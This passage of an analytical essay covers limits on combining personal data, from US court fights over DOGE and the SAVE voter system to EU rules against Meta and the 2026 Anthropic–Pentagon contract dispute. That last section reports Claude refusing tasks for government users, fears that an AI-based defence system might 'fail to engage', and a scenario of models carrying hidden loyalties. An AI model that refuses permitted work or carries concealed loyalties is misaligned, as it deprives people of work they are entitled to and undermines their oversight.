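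In August the Supreme Court had also let the government proceed with a March 2026 presidential order directing Homeland Security to compile a list of citizens in each state. The Court treated the order as an internal instruction that "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch", according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026). It did not approve whatever officials might later do with the lists, writing "On that score, time will tell", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026).

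In republican political theory, a list that officials could use against people is already a problem, but American courts usually require an injury that has happened or is about to happen. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants courts to prevent domination. Some judges have narrowed the gap by treating the unauthorised disclosure of private records as an injury in itself. Judge Sooknanan did so, and so did the full Fourth Circuit appeals court in a case about DOGE and Social Security data, even for people who had not known about the disclosure.

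Courts have ruled both for and against DOGE in other cases. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it to access Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge in Washington rejected a challenge to DOGE's access to Treasury payment data because the plaintiffs had not identified a "final agency action". Cote's ruling against OPM is a clear win for the plaintiffs, but it doesn't settle the law.

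### What a ruling can put back

Cote ruled 21 months after DOGE first gained access to OPM's systems. By then OPM had withdrawn the permissions, so there were none left to set aside. She has not yet decided on a permanent order. The plaintiffs want OPM to delete any data that was extracted, which a court can order, but 20 people could still remember what they read.

SAVE will have more lasting effects even if the challengers eventually win, because states will have downloaded their results, and any state that wrongly cancelled a registration will have to restore it voter by voter. Court rulings can also conflict. While the SAVE case was under way, the government signed settlements in other courts and then argued that Sooknanan's judgment might interfere with them. After a Florida court issued an enforcement order, the League of Women Voters and a privacy group, EPIC, asked to join the Florida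 case to defend the judgment they had won in Washington.

OPM now requires written approval from its senior privacy official for anyone who wants personal information, whether through direct access or extracts. If OPM had followed such a rule in January 2025, most of the 20 people would probably have had to wait. But it already had rules about training and need, and its leaders ignored them. Cote wrote that the effectiveness of any safeguard "depends on the fidelity of those entrusted to observe and enforce them". By that standard, the silo was never fully structural, because it relied on the good intentions of the people in charge.

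The old SAVE was firmer in one way, because for nearly four decades it could not search by Social Security number or take a list, whatever an official wanted. But the department that the limit was supposed to restrain also controlled the software, so rebuilding it took only weeks. In *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, calls for reform of the Privacy Act whichever party holds the White House. Such a reform would be more effective if it gave someone outside the executive branch control over new links between databases, for instance by requiring Congress to approve each one, as it did for E-Verify.

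Voter rolls had a different kind of protection, because the states own them. Texas chose to upload its list, and Louisiana and Virginia agreed to use the new system. If a state does not upload its roll, Homeland Security has no roll to check. Of the databases discussed here, voter rolls are the only ones the president could not obtain by giving an order to a subordinate. He may be able to avoid this limit, because the lists he ordered in March 2026 are to come from Homeland Security itself, whether or not a state asks for one.

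## European limits on combining and reusing personal data

The American Privacy Act restrains only the federal government, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, also covers companies. Since March 2024, a second law, the Digital Markets Act, has restricted how the largest online platforms combine data they already hold. European regulators have spent years enforcing such limits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

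### Purpose limitation and its gaps

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, anyone who collects personal data must state a specific purpose by the time of collection, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. A gym that records members' heart rates to plan their training could not simply sell the readings to a life insurer. The gym would also need one of six legal grounds for using the data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

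Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the rule "rather toothless". The company that wants to reuse the data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and it can skip that judgment if people consent. As with the "routine use" exception in American law, the organisation that the rule restricts does much of the interpreting. The law also presumes that scientific research is compatible with any original purpose, and it does not cover anonymous data.

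Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act is firmer but narrower, since it binds only "gatekeepers", companies the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. A company normally qualifies only if its platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Without a user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from such a platform with data from its other services or from other companies, or sign the user in to another service in order to combine their data.

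### The order against Facebook

Until 2019, anyone who wanted a Facebook account had to let the company collect data about them from Instagram and from outside websites and apps, and link it to their account. In February of that year the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop requiring this. The authority reasoned in *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook* that because Facebook dominated the German market for social networks, consent was not voluntary if people had to give it to get an account. Facebook could still combine the data of users who separately agreed, but it had to let users who refused keep their accounts.

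The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, appealed. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in 2020. The Düsseldorf court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority could apply data protection law. In July 2023 the EU court ruled that it could when deciding whether a dominant company had abused its position. It added that the company must offer users who refuse consent an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

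Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, which made the order final. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) describes the changes Meta had made or promised by then:

| | Before the order | After the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data from Instagram and other Meta services | Linked to the Facebook account | Linked only if the user connects the services |
| Data from outside websites and apps | Linked to the Facebook account | Linked only if the user allows it |
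| Using a Facebook login on other sites | Only for users who let Meta combine everything | Available without combining the rest |

Meta still combines everyone's data for security purposes, for a limited time. The Bundeskartellamt did not declare its competition concerns fully resolved, and it left open whether Meta complied with the Digital Markets Act.

These are real gains, though they came more than five and a half years after the order. Meta's executives can no longer combine a German user's records without that user's permission. But a user who refuses protects only their own records. In the earlier example of the illegal file, one administrator's refusal could stop the whole effort, whereas Meta can still combine the records of everyone who agrees, even if millions refuse. Meta also designs the screens on which users decide.

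### Pay or consent

In November 2023 Meta began asking its European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web (about €120 a year) for Facebook and Instagram without ads. Meta relied on the Court's remark about an appropriate fee.

Consumer groups complained, and the EU's data protection board criticised such offers. In July 2024 the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the offer broke the Digital Markets Act. It confirmed this in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of the company's revenue, because users could not get an equivalent service that used less of their data.

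More importantly, Meta introduced a third option in November 2024, a free version with less personalised ads. In December 2025, still under pressure from the Commission, it undertook to give users a clearer choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less. Unlike the American silos, the limit that the German authority first imposed in 2019 survived a determined and wealthy opponent, partly because no official who answered to Meta could lift it.

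### One model, many purposes

All of this concerned profiles of individual people, and the rules fit AI training badly because it mixes the words of millions. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused in a preliminary ruling, reasoning that Meta was not "combining" data in the sense of Article 5(2) because it was not joining up any particular user's data from different services. On that reading, a gatekeeper can train one model on posts from both services without asking for consent.

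Purpose limitation has a similar gap, which Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier illustrate with a hypothetical hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model that predicts depression and anxiety from speech, using methods that leave no personal data in the model. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it on people who call for a quote.

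The sale is legal because the model counts as anonymous data. The GDPR does apply once the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but a caller who withholds consent may not get insurance. The data the patients volunteered has exposed people who were never in the study and had no say in it. The insurer could get the same result by obtaining the anonymised recordings and training its own model.

The gap may be slightly smaller than this suggests, because the EU's data protection board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that the GDPR still applies when it isn't. But it is also hard to specify the purpose of a general-purpose model. The same language model can draft a love letter, screen job applicants and assess borrowers, and its developer does not have to choose among these uses before training it.

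Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend purpose limitation to the model itself. Their proposal has two parts:

- People may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, must be able to prove why it was originally collected and must keep to that purpose.

The hospital could then share its model with other clinics but not with the insurer. Before training a model, developers would also have to assess how others might misuse it. If they found a high-risk use, they would register the model in a public database. A supervisory authority would decide whether they could release it for anyone to download, or had to keep it on their own computers and give access only to suitable users.

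Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's reasoning is close to the republican idea of domination. They think that merely possessing a model that can estimate anyone's mental health is a form of power, and they want to control that power before anyone uses it. Their companion article, *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), describes the possession of trained models as central to a growing imbalance between data companies and society.

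The proposal works well for the hospital, whose data has one clear purpose, but is much harder to apply to a chatbot. People wrote the text on the web for countless reasons, almost none of which was to train AI, so the proposal would forbid most of today's language models if read strictly. Under a looser reading, a developer could register a purpose like "helping users with text", which rules out very little. The rule would also leave some power untouched. An insurer that recorded its own customers' calls to price insurance could train the same model for that purpose, if it had a legal ground for doing so.

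### The proposal to loosen the rules

EU governments are moving to loosen these limits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, including some that would make it easier to use personal data for AI.

The central change concerns legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets companies process personal data without consent. A company must show that it has a real and specific interest, that it needs the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. A proposed new article of the GDPR would state that developing and operating AI may count as such an interest. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, kept the article in February 2026, moved it to a non-binding recital in May, and restored it as Article 88 bis in September.

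The governments agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It isn't law yet. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In early October the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

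Critics disagree about how much the article would change. The privacy group noyb, in its statement *AI* (2026), calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Under noyb's reading, as described in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, companies that train or use AI would be presumed to have an overriding interest, even in chats and posts from decades ago. European Law Blog's more measured analysis of a draft from October 2 concludes that the three-part test would remain, but that lawmakers would have settled some of it in advance. The data protection board had already accepted that AI developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest, so the change is probably smaller than noyb fears. It would still make it easier for companies to defend their use of the data and harder for people to challenge it.

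Another dispute concerns data in which a code replaces a person's name. noyb thinks the Council's text would regularly put such data outside the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), explains that the definition of personal data would stay the same, but a new article would clarify when coded data is personal. The same file might be personal data for the company that holds the key to the code, but not for an independent company with no realistic way to identify anyone.

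Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, called the AI article the "biggest gift" that EU governments have ever made to American technology companies, as quoted in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*. The AI article would let every company train on old messages, but this would benefit a company with messages from a billion users far more than one with messages from ten thousand users.

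### Market concentration after the GDPR

The best evidence on the GDPR's first months suggests that stricter rules did not hurt the largest companies, even if looser rules help them. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and similar services. These suppliers usually receive data about a site's visitors, so a site can reduce its legal risk by using fewer suppliers.

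The researchers took the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, which left 27,303 sites after they removed duplicates and failed scans. They opened each home page through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers' servers the browser contacted. They first did this just before enforcement began on May 25, 2018, and repeated it 13 times by early December.

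Within about a week, the average site had gone from 14.5 suppliers to 12.4, a drop of 15 percent. Sites mostly kept the big ones. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one of the two, 98.9 percent kept Google's. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from the number of sites each supplier reached, rose in all four of the largest categories:

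| Market | Before | One week after | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase. Without them, the index fell from 46 to 43. The increase was also larger among suppliers that probably used personal data (19 percent) than among the rest (6 percent), as one would expect if the GDPR caused it.

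The index measures shares, so it can rise even when every supplier shrinks. The two largest suppliers' share rose from 9.8 to 10.5 percent of a smaller total, so their reach fell by roughly 8 percent while everyone else's fell by about 15 percent. The GDPR seems to have reduced the data reaching even the biggest suppliers and left them further ahead of their competitors.

By December the overall index was back where it started, but advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated than before. The later figures are less reliable because the GDPR affected sites almost everywhere, so Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, and the use of suppliers had been growing anyway. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that nobody was being punished. Advertising, where the effect lasted,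 was the category that regulators had criticised most, so a better-enforced law might have caused a more lasting increase in concentration.

### Why data limits can favour the largest holders

Johnson and colleagues suggest that privacy rules can help big companies because they can more easily afford lawyers and engineers, people may be more willing to give consent to a company they know, and business partners may trust big companies to follow the rules. Consent notices probably did not cause the 2018 increase in concentration, because the increase was similar on sites with and without them. The sites themselves chose which suppliers to keep.

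Purpose limitation applies to data transfers both between companies and within one, but transfers between companies are far easier to police. Suppose one company runs a weather app, a map app and an advertising business, and three independent companies each run one of these. The independent companies have to send one another data, sign contracts and name each recipient when they ask for consent. The integrated company can move the same data between departments. Johnson and colleagues could detect transfers between companies with an ordinary browser, but nobody outside the integrated company can watch what its departments share.

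AI makes this advantage more valuable as other sources of data close. *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it’s Too Late* (Radsch, 2024) describes publishers and social networks blocking the programs that collect text for AI training. Google doesn't need outside permission to use data from its own platform, YouTube, which receives more than 500 hours of video every minute. X gave itself the right to train AI on its users' posts and banned others from collecting them. Radsch wants regulators to use privacy law against large companies that reuse their own customers' data, because their advantage comes from that reuse.

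A rule that binds only gatekeepers could do this without burdening their competitors. Under Article 5(2), Google needs separate consent to combine location data from its maps with data from its other services, while a start-up with a weather app and a map app only has to follow the GDPR. The Council's position on the Omnibus applies the same idea to government data. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that public bodies could charge very large companies, particularly gatekeepers, higher fees to reuse it.

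A gatekeeper keeps most of its advantage under Article 5(2) if most users agree to let it combine their data. The article also does not restrict what a company does with data inside a single service, and YouTube alone is a huge source. The Act's list of platform services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such. If the Cologne court's reading prevails, training a model on data from several services at once will not count as combining that data.

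### Using data without handing it over

Limits on data can also make AI less capable. The loss may be small where companies collect more than they need. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) showed that data-driven systems could technically use much less data than they do. The loss is likely to be larger in fields such as medicine, where hospitals hold detailed records that few AI developers can use.

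In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control, a way to use such records without giving them up. It requires an AI system to let data owners control which predictions their data supports, and to let users control which sources contribute to the answers they get.

To meet these conditions, developers would build a model in separable parts. A hospital could train one part on its own records, inside hardware that keeps the data encrypted whenever it leaves the chip. When a doctor asked about a rare cancer, the system would send the question only to parts the doctor had chosen and whose owners allowed that kind of use. The hospital could charge for each answer and withdraw its part if it objected to a new use. In an ordinary model, the hospital's records would be mixed with the rest of the training data, and removing their influence would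 be very difficult.

Trask and Strahm think this could make an enormous amount of data available. The largest training set they found was about 180 terabytes, while the world has stored around 180 zettabytes, a billion times as much. That ratio greatly overstates the potential gain, because much of the stored data is duplicate files or footage of empty car parks. But even a small fraction of the world's medical and industrial records could be valuable.

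Some of the technology works. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI tested FlexOlmo, a language model with parts that are trained separately on different datasets and that users can switch on or off. Adding the separately trained parts improved average performance by 41 percent over the part trained only on public data. But this was a research model, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers used stand-ins for some of the private datasets.

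Trask and Strahm acknowledge that somebody still has to assemble the separate components, and they want a government programme to do it, modelled on the one that led to the internet. They expect the privacy technology to slow systems down about as little as encryption slows ordinary websites. That is optimistic for some of their methods, since computing directly on encrypted data has usually been many times slower than normal computing. Attribution may also be hard to define. An answer about a rare cancer depends on one hospital's records, but also on grammar, arithmetic and general medical knowledge that the model learned from millions of other sources.

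It is also unclear how much power data owners would gain. If 1,000 hospitals supplied similar records, any one could leave without making the model noticeably worse, so the company running it would have little reason to negotiate. The hospitals would have to bargain together, and the patients would need some say over what the hospitals agreed to.

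## Anthropic's use restrictions and the Pentagon

An AI company can use its contracts to limit what customers do with its models. This is much easier than building a divided model or passing a law, but the customer may be powerful enough to punish the company for it. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two use restrictions on the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department responded by excluding Anthropic from military work, and two courts disagreed about whether that was legal.

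### Two barred uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It signed agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time.

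Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, or treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense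 Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and his department then ordered its staff to remove Claude from military systems within 180 days. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

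### Each side's argument about power

Anthropic argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit on surveillance. Amodei told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine these records with the government's linked databases to profile almost every adult in the country. No statute clearly forbids this, so a contract allowing all lawful uses would probably permit it.

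On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself. A limit based on reliability is weaker, because a better model could remove the reason for it.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department said in February that it had no interest in either barred use, but it did not want a supplier to be the one deciding. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". (Thayer filed a brief supporting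 the government.)

Anthropic's restrictions also face a democratic objection, since voters elected the president and not Amodei. The republican view holds that the people affected by power must control it. The restrictions do poorly by that standard because the company wrote them and could drop them on its own, as it had already agreed to do with most of its others.

But the same theory counts against the department, because an official who says he has no interest in spying on Americans but insists on keeping the option is like the kindly master.

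"Veto" also overstates Anthropic's power. According to the district court, the company could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Refusing a job amounts to a veto only if nobody else can do it, and Hegseth told Amodei that he "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If Hegseth was right, Anthropic's restrictions did not threaten the military's freedom of action, and they could not protect Americans from surveillance with another company's model.

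### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 statute sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry group that backed Anthropic in court. The challenge under the older statute went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. Two weeks later the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war. The final rulings split the same way:

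| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
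| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The government, by two votes to one |

The rulings differ in large part because the two statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under the older statute, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" in the 2018 statute as controlling something skilfully, for good or bad reasons. Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas did not doubt that it did so with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

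The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

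Lin found these incidents much less alarming. The refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with one executive's remark to a software contractor, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. Lin also found that the two restrictions on the military existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

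The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could change a model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

The remaining worry is close to Forethought's scenario of hidden loyalty, a real danger that tests before delivery might miss. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Excluding Anthropic removed the developer that had stated its limits openly. The military still depends on other developers, who could build limits into their models in secret.

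On free speech, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin noted that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press. The timing can't show whether the department was reacting to the contract dispute or to public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract term and criticised the government in public. Lin had better evidence in Michael's risk assessment, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

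Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, because the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being labelled a national security threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which might count as a risk under the ruling because it could "deny" the government access.

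On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the request and argues that the record of Congress's debates supports a narrower reading of the law than dictionary definitions do. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

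### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the most it could have earned from the agreement it was defending. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to weapons.

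Anthropic did very well in the end, going public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Lin's rulings had blocked the broadest measures against it, including the ban on contractors doing any business with the company. But a company that depended on military contracts might not survive the same treatment, and its executives now know that an appeals court has upheld part of that treatment.

The dispute also hurt the government. Hegseth had told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Trade associations reported that contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude and had no clear guidance on what the rules required. Implementation was still patchy in October, when Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted that the department had not posted the formal order it needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

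Officials also kept using Anthropic's models when they needed them. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, in the spring. In November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

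### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and the limits in the clauses OpenAI published mostly restated existing law and policy. After public criticism, OpenAI announced amendments on March 2. The table compares the terms on the two uses Anthropic had barred.

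| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's first version | OpenAI's amended version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information | No intentional surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No use where law or department policy requires human control | No change |

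The surveillance amendment was a real improvement. It covered the purchased data that Anthropic had warned about, and it kept the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies from using the service unless OpenAI agreed to a further change. Anthropic had lost its own contract, but the dispute over its refusal probably helped strengthen OpenAI's. However, the amended wording forbids "intentional" surveillance, so it might not cover Americans whose records an agency collects while investigating foreigners.

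The weapons clause is much weaker because the department writes the policy that the clause depends on. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and a later secretary could relax it without asking OpenAI.

OpenAI relied more on technical design. It said its models would run only in the cloud, which makes it hard to build them into a drone that may lose its connection, and that it would keep control of its own safety software. Amodei called this kind of arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If the software works, though, OpenAI has more control over military use than Anthropic ever had, because it can block a request while Anthropic could only object. The department could then declare OpenAI a supply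 chain risk whenever the two had a dispute, under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate".

The barred uses became somewhat harder to carry out because two developers now have written limits on surveillance. Otherwise, the department mainly needed a different supplier, and it found one the same day.

### When only one supplier has to agree

In the earlier example of the illegal file, the leader needed all four administrators to comply, but a government choosing among competing AI companies needs only one. If four companies would each independently refuse a job with probability one half, the chance that all four refuse is only one in sixteen.

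Even very principled companies could not be relied on to all refuse. If each independently refused nine times in ten, the chance that all of them refused would be about 66 percent with four companies (0.9⁴) and 35 percent with ten. Breaking up the AI industry would therefore weaken company use restrictions, although it would help in other ways. A downloadable model weakens them further, because the government can run it without asking anybody.

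Suppliers could try to agree on shared use restrictions. This is risky under American competition law, since competitors who jointly refuse to sell on certain terms may be running an illegal boycott. An agreement would also make Hegseth's complaint much more convincing. The military has other choices when one company refuses a job, but if every capable developer joined the agreement, a handful of executives would have a real veto.

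Employees could also push the leading companies toward a common position, because the same engineers could work at any of them. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Employees will also lose influence as AI writes more of the code, just as soldiers would if robots could replace them.

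### Microsoft and an Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft's dispute with a military customer a year earlier shows how quickly the customer can move. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

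Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It was in a stronger position than Anthropic in that it ran the computers and could switch the services off, but it had learned of the problem from journalists. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data, out of respect for privacy, and had relied on its own business records. A company that promises not to look at its customers' data will often find out late that one of them has broken the rules.

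The withdrawal seems to have had little effect on the unit. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Its decision still set a precedent, since large technology companies had rarely cut off a military customer over surveillance. But the people in the recordings had no say in Microsoft's terms and could not stop another company from storing their calls.

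### Limits set by legislatures

A statute could apply to the government itself, so it would cover every supplier, every downloaded model and anything government engineers built. It would also address the complaint about unelected executives. The majority in Washington left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks of restricted AI against those of unrestricted AI, but it was interpreting a law that Congress could change.

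Two bills address the uses that Anthropic barred. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would stop the department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, from letting autonomous weapons kill without human approval, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It directly addresses the gap that Amodei described, and would apply whether an agency analysed the records with AI or by hand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not.

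Companies can restrict the use of their AI models much faster than Congress can. Anthropic had its limits in place before Congress had seriously debated them, and it could adjust them as it learned what its models did badly. A law may be out of date by the time it passes, and a president who wants to keep the restricted uses available can veto it. Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

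| | Limit in a company's contract | Limit in a statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | One supplier's customers | The government, whatever system it uses |
| Who can lift it | The company, or the customer by changing supplier | Congress, or officials with power to grant exemptions |
| Who is likely to notice a breach | The company, if it can see how customers use its models | Inspectors, courts and congressional committees, if secrecy rules let them |
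| Who can punish a breach | The company, by ending the contract | Courts, or Congress by cutting funds |

Enforcement is difficult in both cases. People can't easily sue over a profile they don't know exists, so a ban on surveillance would work better if it gave an independent inspector access to the department's AI systems and their logs.

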